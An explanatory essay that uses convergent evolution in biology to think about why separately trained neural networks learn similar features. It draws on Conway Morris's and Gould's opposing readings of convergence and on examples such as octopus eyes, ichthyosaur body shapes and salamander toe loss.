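# Convergent evolution as an analogy for features that different neural networks share

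## Convergent evolution, learned features and the comparison between them

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Birds and bats both fly, for example, though their last common ancestor did not. Researchers have seen something that looks similar in artificial neural networks, the learning systems behind image recognition and chatbots. Two networks trained separately often develop similar internal parts, and several recent papers use the biologists' term for this. Biologists still disagree about why lineages converge and what can be concluded when they do, and that disagreement carries over to the comparison with neural networks.

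### The octopus eye and the edge detector

Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto the retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats these eyes as a classic case of convergence, because the last common ancestor of molluscs and chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) had no image-forming eye. The two eyes also differ in ways that fit separate histories. The vertebrate retina is back to front, so light must cross several layers of cells to reach the photoreceptors, while in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid) light reaches them directly. The vertebrate retina also contains nerve cells that process the signal there, whereas the squid retina has only four cell types and the processing seems to happen in the brain's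 large optic lobes.

The separation is not complete, though, because more than 60% of the gene transcripts in the octopus eye have counterparts that are active in vertebrate eyes. *Genetic mechanisms involved in the evolution of the cephalopod camera eye* recounts how the discovery of shared regulatory genes changed biologists' view of eyes as a clean example of convergence. Genes such as *Pax-6* can make a fly grow eyes in the wrong places, and most of the genes involved in eye development are older than the split between jellyfish and bilaterally symmetrical animals. So octopuses and vertebrates evolved their camera eyes separately, but partly from the same genes. It is less clear how much these shared genes explain. Eyes arose at least nine times within the cnidarians (jellyfish and their relatives). *Comparative Analysis of Convergent Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*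 (Picciani, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared three of those lineages and found that gene activity in the eye-bearing tissue was mostly particular to each one.

An image classifier takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the picture, using weights that start random. After training on photographs, many of these units respond strongly to a boundary between light and dark at one particular angle and weakly to anything else. Engineers call such units Gabor filters. Nobody writes them into the program, yet *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it as widely accepted that the first layer of any vision model trained on natural images will learn them.

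Humans and mice have oriented edge detectors too. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard explanation that such detectors are the optimal way to break down natural images when energy is limited. But these networks, like the eyes, also share basic components. Their first-layer units all take input from small patches and apply the same weights across the whole image. Perhaps networks built this way simply learn to detect short stripes easily.

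### The biologists' terms

*Homology* is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The forelimbs of bats and birds are homologous because both descend from the forelimb of an early four-legged animal. Whether a similarity counts as homology depends on the level of description. Wings are homologous among winged insects, as *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* points out, but the wings of insects, birds and bats arose independently.

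*Homoplasy* is similarity between lineages that they did not inherit from a common ancestor. Snakes and legless lizards, for example, lost their legs separately. The zoologist Ray Lankester coined the word in 1870. It describes a pattern without implying a cause, and both selection and random drift can produce homoplasy.

*Convergence* means independently developing a similar trait, whatever the cause. For example, dolphins and the extinct marine reptiles called ichthyosaurs separately evolved a body that tapers at each end and moves easily through water.

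*Parallelism* is convergence produced through the same inherited developmental pathway in each lineage. In insects, this pathway can be as short as a single protein. Species from six insect orders have become resistant to cardiotonic steroids, a family of heart poisons, through changes to the same inherited sodium pump. Of 76 resistance-related substitutions in 21 such species, 58 occurred in at least two lineages, and 30 were at just two positions in the protein.

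Many biologists use "convergence" more narrowly, as the opposite of parallelism, but they disagree about how to distinguish the two. *Quantifying the extent of morphological homoplasy* describes a split between those who go by whether the same genes changed and those who go by whether the ancestors already looked alike. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* criticizes every proposed criterion. Nobody has said how distant two organisms must be before they count as unrelated, and "the same mechanism" might mean the same mutation, the same gene or only the same pathway. Comparisons between neural networks have a similar problem, because "the same architecture" can mean an identical design or only a broadly similar one.

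### The terms for networks

A network's *architecture* is its fixed design, which consists of its layers, the connections between them, and the nonlinearities. Nonlinearities are simple functions applied between layers, and without them the whole network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The *parameters* are the network's adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights. A *training run* is a single process of adjusting the parameters from random starting values to their final values.

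Gradient descent is the procedure that gets from one to the other. An engineer first chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data: how often it mislabels photographs, say, or how poorly it predicts the next word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic update rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

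Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for every parameter at once, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The rule moves each parameter a little way in the opposite direction, and η, the learning rate, sets how far. Then the computer works out the gradient again at the new position and takes another step, many thousands of times over. The starting values θ(0) are random draws, so two runs of the same program begin in different places. Nothing in the rule mentions edges, or any other feature. (Engineers also say that training "converges" when the loss stops falling, which is a different sense of the word.)

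A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. For each input, every unit produces a number called its activation. A network often represents a feature as a direction in these activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the units in a layer, but sometimes a single unit is enough. The *representation* is the whole pattern of activations that the network produces across inputs. Two networks can have similar representations even when no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

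*Inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network that applies the same small filters everywhere in an image tends to learn to identify an object the same way wherever it appears, even if the training photographs could be fitted without doing so.

### What corresponds to what

| In evolution | In network training | How well the pair fits |
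|---|---|---|
| Environment | Data and training objective | Fairly well, though people select the data and write the objective |
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Loose: selection sorts variants that already exist, while gradient descent calculates each change |
| Development | Architecture, with the tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into units) | Loose: development evolves, while engineers fix the architecture before training |
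| Genotype | Parameters | Loose: genes build a body through development, while the parameters are part of the working network itself |
| Trait | Feature | Fairly well, given some test of when two features are the same |
| Lineage | Training run | Loose: lineages branch from common ancestors, while runs start from separate random draws |

Four loose rows out of six is a lot, but they do not all do the same damage.

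The difference between selection and gradient descent in the table is the most obvious worry about the analogy. Selection needs a population whose members differ, and no one computes in advance which mutation would help. Gradient descent alters a single network and gets its direction from the loss at every step. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) uses this contrast to argue for a shared constraint. Brains come from selection, development and local changes between nerve cells under a tight energy budget, while artificial networks come from gradient-based optimisation with abundant computing power. If such different processes yield similar representations, the similarity is probably not an accident of one training procedure, and some shared constraint must be producing it. This inference is reasonable when comparing a brain with a network, but it doesn't help when comparing two networks,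 since gradient descent produced both.

Two networks trained from scratch have no common ancestor, so strictly speaking no feature of one is homologous to a feature of the other, and every likeness between them is homoplasy. (Models that start from a copy of the same trained parameters are the exception, because they do share features by descent.) Separately trained networks do share a design, which engineers copied from one project to the next. The architecture therefore plays the part that inherited development plays in animals, and a feature that recurs because of the architecture would be a case of parallelism. The comparison between lineages and training runs is useful here, even with a poor fit in the table, because it distinguishes features that arose independently from features that arose for independent reasons.

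The tokenizer is hard to classify in this analogy. Engineers set it before training, as they do the architecture, but they usually derive it from a body of text, so it also reflects some of the environment.

### How the comparison entered the field

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether different networks learn the same representations and developed a method for investigating this. They trained four networks that differed only in their random initialization on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each was a slightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers (layers of sliding filters) followed by three fully connected ones. The networks reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but this didn't show whether they had learned the same features.

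Comparing them takes care because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. (*Repeated evolution of similar phenotypes* discusses a similar "many-to-one" mapping in biology, where different genetic routes can lead to one phenotype.) Li and colleagues therefore recorded every unit's activations over the ImageNet validation images, computed the correlation between each unit in one network and each unit in the same layer of another, and paired every unit with its best match. In the first layer, which contains the edge detectors, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

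These figures probably understate the agreement. One network might use six filters to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five, leaving at least one filter without a partner even though both networks cover the same faces. So Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a small weighted combination of units in the other network. The prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks share small groups of dimensions but not the particular units that span them. For the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without any pressure to use few units, and they could not fully explain why. Low agreement in these layers may mean that the features differ, or only that the method failed to match them.

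The experiment could reveal little about why networks converge, because all four networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. The paper left the comparison of different architectures for future work. A small follow-up, *Agent Embeddings* (2018), applied the same approach to networks that balance a pole on a cart, and reported that the good networks had more convergent representations even though their actions diverged.

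Five years after Li's paper, Olah and colleagues made the larger claim, the third of their three "speculative claims" about neural networks. They called it universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their best example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved boundary at a given orientation. They found curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), along with a feature nobody had thought to look for, which detects places where fine texture meets smooth texture. They also saw some low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a different set of photographs.

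This went beyond Li's evidence because the architectures differed, though not by much, since all four are convolutional networks. The two collections were also alike in that people took and selected the photographs. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was only anecdotal. They also saw a weakness in using correlation as a test. A fur detector and a whole-dog detector will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are different features. They thought a proper demonstration would characterise a feature in several models and then show that the same structure of weights produces it in each.

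They explained why universality matters with an analogy from biology, though not yet the one with convergent evolution. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, there would be little point in a general science of cells. Similarly, if universality mostly fails, researchers will have to study a few important models one at a time. If it holds in its strongest form, they can hope to compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies across models.

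Claims became broader from 2024. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that capable models are approaching one shared representation of reality, and suggested that networks resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the phrase "convergent evolution" for a comparison of 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models with higher benchmark scores also resembled the scans more, with a correlation of 0.89 among 36 language models and 0.53 among 594 vision models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the term to the way language models represent numbers. Both papers illustrate the term with the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, but Shen and colleagues attribute the similarity they found to the shared demands of the task, while Fu and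 colleagues attribute theirs to shared training data and tokenization.

The phrase is also used for similarities in how people design AI architectures. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) counts 14 design traits, such as attention mechanisms, that were each invented at least three times by separate research groups. The inventors could read one another's papers, and the traits they invented have little bearing on what a network learns by itself.

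### Two questions

Biologists have two main readings of convergence. On the optima reading, which the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris defends, lineages converge because few solutions work well. On the constraint reading, associated with his fellow palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, they converge because they are built alike. Both readings could apply to gradient descent. It reduces the loss, so many runs should arrive at a solution that works much better than its rivals. But it can only reach solutions that the architecture allows, and the architecture also shapes its starting point. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random parameters scored 0.864 against one another on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while trained models scored only 0.612. The paper attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared design. That may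 be right, but the two scores alone cannot rule out that training removed the original similarity and created a different one. Bosch and colleagues would reject a choice between a single best solution and shared construction alone. They expect systems to share representations wherever their constraints overlap, and they count data, objectives and architecture all as constraints.

What we can infer from convergence depends on its cause. If separately trained networks agree on a feature because there are few good ways to describe the world, their agreement is some reason to think that the feature picks out something real. But if they agree because engineers gave them the same architecture, or because they all learned from pictures and text that people chose to produce, a thousand networks that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

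## Conway Morris: repeated evolution shows that good solutions are few

As a young man, Simon Conway Morris redescribed animals from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian rock formation about 511 million years old. Many of them resembled no known group, which seemed to be evidence against convergence. Gould built *Wonderful Life* (1989) around these animals, as Losos recounts in *Improbable Destinies* (2017), and made Conway Morris the book's scientific hero. Gould argued that which of them left descendants was a matter of luck, and that a replay of the "tape of life" would lead to a different living world. But later finds led researchers to place several of these animals in familiar groups. *Hallucigenia*, for example, now appears to be a relative of velvet worms. Conway Morris ended his own book on the site, *The Crucible of Creation* (1998), with a discussion of how common convergence is, and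 his *Life's Solution* (2003) presented convergence as the main pattern in the history of life.

In 2003 Conway Morris wrote about "biological hyperspace", the space of all the forms that organisms could take. He thinks this space is vast but only a small part of it could support life, and lineages keep reaching that part. In *Evolution*, he describes "a landscape that leaves evolution with surprisingly few choices" (Conway Morris, 2010). He considers natural selection settled, but wants an explanation for why it keeps producing the same things. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarizes his answer as a finite number of engineering solutions to the problems of a finite set of niches, and repeats his comparison of evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls down to the ocean.

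### From repetition to scarcity

The argument starts from a similar trait in two lineages whose last common ancestor lacked it. Their more recent ancestors also differed from each other, so the similarity does not come from a shared starting point. Chance could produce a match, but this is less plausible when the match is more detailed or more lineages share it. The remaining explanation is that something acted on both lineages, either a similar environment or a physical law that applies everywhere. Many biologists would accept the argument this far. Ord and Summers (2015) write in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* that repeated evolution suggests to many observers that the lineages shared some selection pressure.

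Conway Morris goes further and concludes that few other solutions were available to selection. A simple calculation shows the appeal of this inference. Suppose a problem has k solutions, equally good and equally easy to reach, and n lineages each arrive at one independently. The chance that they all arrive at the same one is 1/k^(n−1). With ten solutions, two lineages would match one time in ten, and four lineages one time in a thousand. Repeated convergence therefore suggests that the problem has few solutions.

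The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the ten solutions are equally easy to reach. If the lineages share inherited machinery that makes one solution much easier to build, as Gould's side argues, they will all evolve that one, however well the other nine would have worked. The calculation also has to include every lineage that faced the problem, not just the ones biologists noticed because they matched.

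Conway Morris recognizes the difficulty about starting points. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that gave rise to birds. But theropods already walked on two legs and had body coverings that could become flight feathers, so perhaps this only shows that theropods easily evolve into birds. To address how likely theropods were to evolve in the first place, he points to *Effigia*, a Triassic reptile from outside the dinosaurs with a strikingly theropod-like build. Palaeontologists had mistaken its close relative *Shuvosaurus* for a dinosaur. This example widens the range of starting points, but *Effigia* and the theropods were both reptiles with the same basic skeleton, so a sceptic could raise the same doubt again.

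If good solutions were scarce and ancestry mattered little, distant relatives should converge about as readily as close ones. Ord and Summers tested this by collecting ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. The reports became rarer as the lineages became more distantly related, even though far more pairs of species are distantly related than closely related. The drop was steep for body form and much weaker for behaviour and physiology. Published reports reflect what biologists choose to study, so the survey isn't conclusive. Still, anatomy supplies most of the famous examples of convergence and shows the strongest influence of ancestry, which is awkward for Conway Morris's argument.

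### Adaptive landscapes

Biologists often picture this as an adaptive landscape. Each position represents a combination of traits, and its height represents fitness, meaning how well organisms with those traits survive and reproduce in a given environment. Selection tends to move a population uphill, because fitter variants leave more offspring. At a peak, every small change in traits reduces fitness. A population that reaches one will usually stay there, even if there is a higher peak elsewhere, because it would have to pass through less fit forms to get there.

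In these terms, Conway Morris thinks that the landscape has few peaks and that populations can climb them from many sides. If it had thousands of peaks of similar height, each population would climb the nearest one, and lineages that reached the same peak would probably have started close together. Lineages that converge need not have found the best solution, however, because, as *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* points out, populations can converge on a local peak over a short period without ever reaching the highest one.

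The picture can also become circular. If the only evidence for a peak is that lineages ended up there, the peak cannot explain why they did. To avoid this, biologists have to estimate fitness without relying on where lineages ended up.

### Ichthyosaurs and dolphins

Streamlined swimmers look like the ideal case, because engineers can calculate drag without knowing anything about animals. Ichthyosaurs and dolphins both descend from animals that lived on land. The drag on a body moving steadily through water is

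D = ½ ρ u² S C

where ρ is the density of the water, u the speed, S the wetted surface area and C the drag coefficient, which depends largely on shape. For a given volume, a long thin body has a lot of surface and so a lot of friction. A short fat one leaves a larger wake, which holds it back. The best shape should lie in between. Classic experiments on smooth, torpedo-like bodies of equal volume put it at a length of about 4.5 times the greatest diameter, and biologists have often used this number as a sign that an animal's body minimizes drag.

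Gutarra, Moon and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of body plan evolution on the hydrodynamic drag and energy requirements*, checked whether it holds for real body shapes. They simulated water flowing around digital models of a bottlenose dolphin and nine ichthyosaurs, from early eel-like forms to late fish-shaped ones. When they scaled all the models to the same length, the early forms had about 1.4 times as much drag per unit of volume as the later ones. But a thin animal weighs less than a deep-bodied one of the same length. When they scaled the models to the same volume, which they considered the fairer comparison, the difference between early and late forms disappeared. The length-to-diameter ratios, which ranged from 4.4 to 9, did not predict drag. *Cartorhynchus*, an early form with a ratio of 8.4, had the lowest drag when the models had no limbs.

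So a wide range of body shapes have similarly low drag, whereas the textbook example depends on one shape having clearly lower drag than the others. Early ichthyosaurs already had low-drag shapes, and Gutarra and colleagues concluded that selection for lower drag did not produce the deep, dolphin-like body.

Changes in swimming style and body size mattered much more. The energy an animal needs to move each kilogram of its body a given distance is D/(ηm), where D is drag, m is the animal's mass and η is its propulsive efficiency, the share of its mechanical work that becomes useful thrust. η is about 0.48 for eels, which bend the whole body, and about 0.81 for dolphins, which swim with the tail. Size had the largest effect, because surface area grows with the square of length and volume with the cube. Doubling the length cut drag per unit of volume by about 55%. At the same speed, a 40 cm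 *Cartorhynchus* would have used 24 times as much energy per kilogram as a 4 m *Ophthalmosaurus*, or about 42 times as much with swimming style included.

The deep body may still be a good solution to a different problem. Gutarra and colleagues suggest that a stiff, deep trunk could hold the large muscles that power a tail fin, and could also help an animal keep warm. Their calculation does not test the first possibility, because their models did not bend and they assigned the dolphin's efficiency to the later ichthyosaurs based on those animals' tails. Nobody has yet derived the dolphin shape from the physics of tail-driven swimming the way engineers derived the figure of 4.5 from drag.

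Plesiosaurs also succeeded in the same seas with a different way of swimming, "flying" underwater with four large, stiff flippers. *Large size in aquatic tetrapods compensates for high drag* describes ichthyosaurs and the wider group that includes plesiosaurs as the longest-lasting and most diverse of the reptiles that returned to the sea in that era. Anyone who argues that there are few good solutions to ocean swimming has to include the plesiosaur's among them.

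### Which limits come from physics

In *Convergence, contingency & morphospace*, a review of the palaeontologist George McGhee's book *Convergent Evolution*, Currie (2012) explains McGhee's distinction between functional and developmental constraints on form. Functional constraint limits form because only some designs work. For example, there are only so many ways to fly. Developmental constraint limits form because organisms can only grow in certain ways, which steers evolution down the same routes repeatedly. McGhee imagines the space of all possible forms with two overlapping regions, one for forms that would work and one for forms that life on Earth could grow. Everything alive is in the overlap. Two-headed snakes can grow but do not survive in the wild. Forms that would work but that no organism on Earth could grow might exist on other planets.

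McGhee's long list of convergences includes trees, which it describes as evolving in nine separate plant lineages (Klimentidis, 2012, *On the Limits of Diversity*). McGhee argues that the functional limits behind such cases follow from physics, so they would apply on any planet with similar gravity and atmosphere. This view is close to Conway Morris's and would make evolution predictable in principle.

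Currie thinks that this works for only some functional limits. The vultures of the Old World and the Americas evolved separately, and aerodynamics may explain why both have large wings. It can't explain their acidic stomachs, which are useful only where there are carcasses full of harmful bacteria. A cheetah's speed is likewise useful only where there is fast prey to chase. These problems arise from other organisms, which have histories of their own. In *Constraint Boundaries in the Evolution of Form*, McGhee himself lists the movement of the boundaries over geological time as a problem his theory did not yet cover.

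Currie also objects that McGhee uses known convergences to work out where the boundaries are, so the boundaries cannot explain the convergences. He prefers smaller spaces, such as the one the palaeontologist David Raup built for coiled shells. Raup generated shells from three geometric quantities, compared them with real ones, and found that much of the space was empty. Because the space came from geometry alone, the gaps were a real finding. A kind of shell may be missing because it would work badly or because no animal can grow it, so the gaps still needed explaining.

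The optima reading holds in a particular case only if we can state the problem without looking at the animals that solved it, and there is a reason why other solutions fail. One of Conway Morris's examples comes close to meeting both conditions. Many viruses have a polyhedral protein coat, and some bacteria build very similar shells, called carboxysomes, around certain enzymes. Proposed models of the carboxysome shell use 740 six-sided protein units and 12 five-sided ones. Six-sided tiles that meet three at a corner make a flat sheet, and a theorem of Euler's implies that it takes exactly 12 five-sided tiles to close the sheet into a ball. Geometry therefore rules out the alternatives, but only for shells made from these kinds of tile.

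Most cases are less clear-cut. Ord and Summers found many reports of different traits doing the same job in different lineages, among both distant and close relatives, and in each case an alternative solution worked. Neural networks meet the first condition better than animals do, because engineers specify the problem as a loss before training starts. That doesn't help with the second condition, because a loss can score any solution but doesn't show how many others would score as well.

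### Innovations that seem to have happened once

If good solutions are few and lineages keep finding them, major innovations should not be unique. Yet some appear to have evolved only once, and *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that biologists generally take this as a sign that these innovations were unlikely.

Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, challenges that interpretation. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations, including the genetic code, sex and feathers, with 55 that had evolved more than once, such as eyes and the injection of venom. According to Live Science, most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. Difficulty alone does not obviously explain this age difference. Vermeij attributes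 it to lost evidence. A lineage that evolved an innovation 600 million years ago and then died out may have left no fossils, so an innovation that evolved several times can look as if it evolved once.

Conway Morris makes a similar suggestion about mitochondria, the parts of complex cells that release energy from food. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell, and the evidence suggests that this happened only once. He thinks it could have happened several times, with their shared function making the resulting mitochondria so alike that biologists can no longer tell them apart. His example for chloroplasts, which capture light in plants, is more concrete. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium separately from the ancestors of plants.

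Vermeij's argument weakens the evidence against Conway Morris but adds little in his favour. Repeated origins may be missing from the record, but the gaps are not evidence that any occurred. Competition from earlier arrivals may also keep an innovation rare. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that organisms evolved ways to live on light twice, early on and by fundamentally different routes, and then filled the available niches so completely that no newcomer could compete. This would also mean that a rare innovation need not have been unlikely. But other systems might have worked well if they had come first, so there may be more good solutions than the surviving ones suggest.

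### Inevitable humans

Conway Morris extends the argument to humans. The subtitle of *Life's Solution* is *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, and he repeats its claim that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". He recognizes that this would fail if the major steps on the way were flukes, so he argues that the parts for each step were available early or evolved more than once. Take the nervous system, for example. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals use to receive signals between nerve cells. Plants make acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that carry those signals. Sodium channels, which nerves need to fire, evolved separately in bacteria and in single-celled relatives of animals and plants. He infers that a nervous system was far less improbable than it might seem.

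Having the parts early makes a step possible but not necessarily likely, and every step has to happen. If there were ten steps, each with a 90% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 35% chance. Conway Morris could fairly reply that each step could happen in many lineages over a very long time, which would raise the odds, but nobody knows by how much.

Losos objects that lists of convergences prove little, because it would be just as easy to list species without counterparts. Elephants, giraffes and the platypus each evolved once. Kangaroos fill the ecological role in Australia that deer and bison fill elsewhere, but look nothing like them. Human-like intelligence also has no counterpart. Human language is the one clear exception to the pattern Vermeij explains, because it is both unique and recent. According to UC Davis, his university, Vermeij still expects language to reappear because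 it is a good enough idea.

Conway Morris answers this kind of objection most clearly when he discusses a laboratory experiment. Richard Lenski's group kept twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations. After more than 30,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on citrate, and the experimenters presented this as a case of historical contingency. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were a matter of luck. But he points out that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild can do so with genes carried on plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between bacteria. In his view, the contingency is therefore real but "of only parochial relevance", because luck affects which lineage evolves an ability, not whether some lineage will.

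This reply works for citrate because many other organisms use it. No other organism has a mind like ours, unless we define such a mind loosely. Turner and Margenot, in *The Deep Structure of Biology*, mention a definition of intelligence as "adaptively variable behavior", which would include plants. The crows that Conway Morris cites are better evidence, since they seem to have evolved some of the same mental abilities separately. But a crow's mind is still very different from a human's, and nobody has described a problem that other animals have also faced and that only a human-like mind could solve. Most other animals manage without one.

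## Gould: repeated evolution shows what lineages inherit

Gould agreed with Conway Morris that evolution often repeats itself, but disagreed about the cause, and therefore about whether the same things would evolve again if history had gone differently. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he claimed that a replay of life's history would have a different outcome. In *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), he claimed that lineages often evolve similar traits because they inherited the same developmental pathways. Either claim could be true without the other, but Gould needed the second to answer the most obvious objection to the first, which is that evolution often repeats itself.

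### The replay

Gould's main thought experiment goes back to the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most of the major groups of animals appeared. Other kinds of animal lived alongside them and died out. Gould argued that no biologist at the time could have picked the survivors from how complex, specialized or prominent the animals were. Later animals inherited their body plans from those survivors, so different survivors would have led evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

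Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, call this the radical contingency thesis. They consider an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories. This definition concerns how often an outcome would occur, so even an outcome that someone could have predicted can be radically contingent. For example, the rise of mammals would still have depended on an asteroid even if an observer in the age of dinosaurs had known the asteroid was coming and correctly predicted that mammals would take over.

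Gould accepted that physical laws restrict the general forms of organisms, and Powell and Mariscal think he would have readily granted that complex swimming animals evolve streamlined bodies wherever they appear. But he thought these laws left a great deal undetermined, including almost everything interesting in the history of life. Powell and Mariscal object that he never explained why broad, law-like patterns should be less interesting than the details. Years earlier, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin had criticized biologists who acknowledge a rival explanation but then apply it so narrowly that it no longer matters. Gould seems to treat physical laws the same way.

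Powell and Mariscal argue that the question remains open, even though later finds moved several Burgess Shale animals into familiar groups and so seem to count against Gould. If today's body plans survived because they worked better, they must have outcompeted a wide range of early designs. Evidence that the early animals were less varied than Gould believed therefore weakens his opponents' case too. But the replay claim still lacks enough support. Nobody can rerun the Cambrian, laboratory replays with microbes cover far too little time, and Powell and Mariscal consider thought experiments of this kind inconclusive.

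Gould wanted to show that natural selection within populations cannot by itself explain the large-scale pattern of life. Pointing to accidents was not enough, because selection can also make outcomes contingent. McConwell and Currie point out in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that the result may depend on which of several mutations happens to come first. Gould therefore needed sources of contingency outside selection. Two candidates are mass extinctions and the developmental systems that lineages happen to inherit.

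### How inheritance protects the replay claim

In 2002, Gould used crustaceans as one example of how features could evolve repeatedly even if a replay of evolution would turn out differently. Several crustacean lineages separately turned front walking legs into feeding limbs called maxillipeds, and each time selection reused the same inherited developmental pathway. This repetition depended on an ancestor whose legs developed in that way, so maxillipeds might never evolve in a history without that ancestor. A hundred more crustacean lineages with maxillipeds would not change this, since all of them would have inherited the pathway from the same ancestor.

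Powell and Mariscal go further and argue that Gould's view predicts this kind of repetition, since related lineages should keep making the changes that their inherited development makes easy. Gould almost certainly never denied that evolution repeats itself, though McGhee's *Convergent Evolution* treats this repetition as a refutation of his view.

This defence works only if the inherited pathway caused the repetition and the pathway could easily have been different. Powell and Mariscal call cases that meet both conditions "Gouldian repetition". The hammerhead ribozyme, a small RNA molecule that cuts itself, may meet only the first condition. It has evolved many times, quite possibly because of built-in biases in how RNA sequences correspond to working molecules. If so, the bias did not come from an accident in one lineage's past, and we might expect the same molecule in any history that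 contained RNA.

The defence can also be applied too easily, because all animals share some ancestry and any match between them could be attributed to common inheritance. To avoid this, defenders of Gould's view need evidence, independent of the match itself, about how development limits the available variants.

### Salamander toes

Salamanders provide some of the best evidence of this kind. Most species have five toes on each hind foot, but many have independently evolved to have only four. In 1991, the zoologist David Wake used cases like this to ask whether repeated evolution results from natural selection or from limits on how bodies can develop.

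The number of toes depends partly on how many cells are in the limb bud, the small bulge on the embryo that grows into a leg. A species can end up with fewer cells there if its whole body becomes smaller, or if its cells become larger so that fewer of them fit. There may then be too few cells for a fifth toe. Four toes need not have been an advantage to any of these species. Selection might have favoured a small body, for example, and the loss of a toe was a side effect.

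In the 1980s Pere Alberch and Emily Gale tested this idea by applying colchicine, a drug that blocks cell division, to the limb buds of axolotls (a kind of salamander) and clawed frogs. The treated feet were smaller and often lacked toes. Axolotls tended to lose the fifth toe, at the outer edge of the foot, while the frogs tended to lose the first, at the inner edge. Salamander and frog species that have lost toes during evolution show the same difference. In both groups, the toe most likely to disappear is the one that forms last in the embryo.

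No selection took place in this experiment, so the difference between the frogs and the salamanders must have come from how their feet develop. This is strong evidence that development determines which toe is lost first, but weaker evidence about why so many salamander lineages lost a toe at all, because the experiment did not compare how well four-toed and five-toed animals survive. It also used only one species to represent each of these two very large groups.

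One or two in every thousand human babies are born with an extra finger or toe, and similar mutations occur in other four-limbed animals. Yet species that normally have more than five digits on a limb are very rare. Development can clearly produce extra digits, so selection must be removing them, perhaps because the mutations do other damage. Selection can therefore limit the gain of toes, while development can limit their loss.

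### What a match can't settle

Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, argues that convergence alone doesn't prove that a trait is an adaptation or that development constrained it. Some convergence happens by chance. Each position in a DNA sequence has only four possible states, so distantly related species will sometimes arrive at the same one. Simulations also produce a good deal of convergence in body traits when only random drift is changing them.

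Biologists usually also check whether the lineages with the trait live in similar environments. This is better evidence of adaptation, but a by-product can also be associated with an environment. Some salamanders became small by keeping juvenile features into adulthood, and webbed feet can be one of those features. If several lineages in the same habitat became small this way, webbed feet would be associated with that habitat, and a biologist might conclude that the webbing was useful there. Functional studies found that some species with webbed feet can cling to smooth, wet surfaces, but many cannot.

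Similar forms can also work differently. Trees are among McGhee's main examples of convergence, but some extinct trees related to today's clubmosses lacked tissues that modern trees have, and would have struggled to maintain a tall trunk for long. They probably grew tall only late in life, when they reproduced. If so, they aren't evidence that plants repeatedly evolved the same way of being a tree.

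When lineages evolve the same trait through the same gene, they were not necessarily constrained to use it. Other routes may have been open, and this one may have been the best. Stern (2013) argues that if several mutations could have produced a similar trait and the same one keeps spreading, its repeated success can be evidence that selection favoured it over the others. A gene may also keep turning up because it is large and so mutates more often, or because researchers look at it first. Losos gives *Mc1r*, a gene that affects how dark an animal's skin, fur or feathers are, as a prime example of this last problem.

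Losos recommends studying variation and selection directly. No adult centipede has an even number of leg pairs, even as a rare variant within a species, which suggests that centipede development cannot produce an even number. When a form is missing among species, researchers can try to produce it by breeding or by altering genes. If they succeed, they can measure whether it does worse than the forms found in nature. Some cases remain ambiguous, because if a variant starts to develop and the embryo then dies, biologists could call that either a developmental constraint or selection against a bad design.

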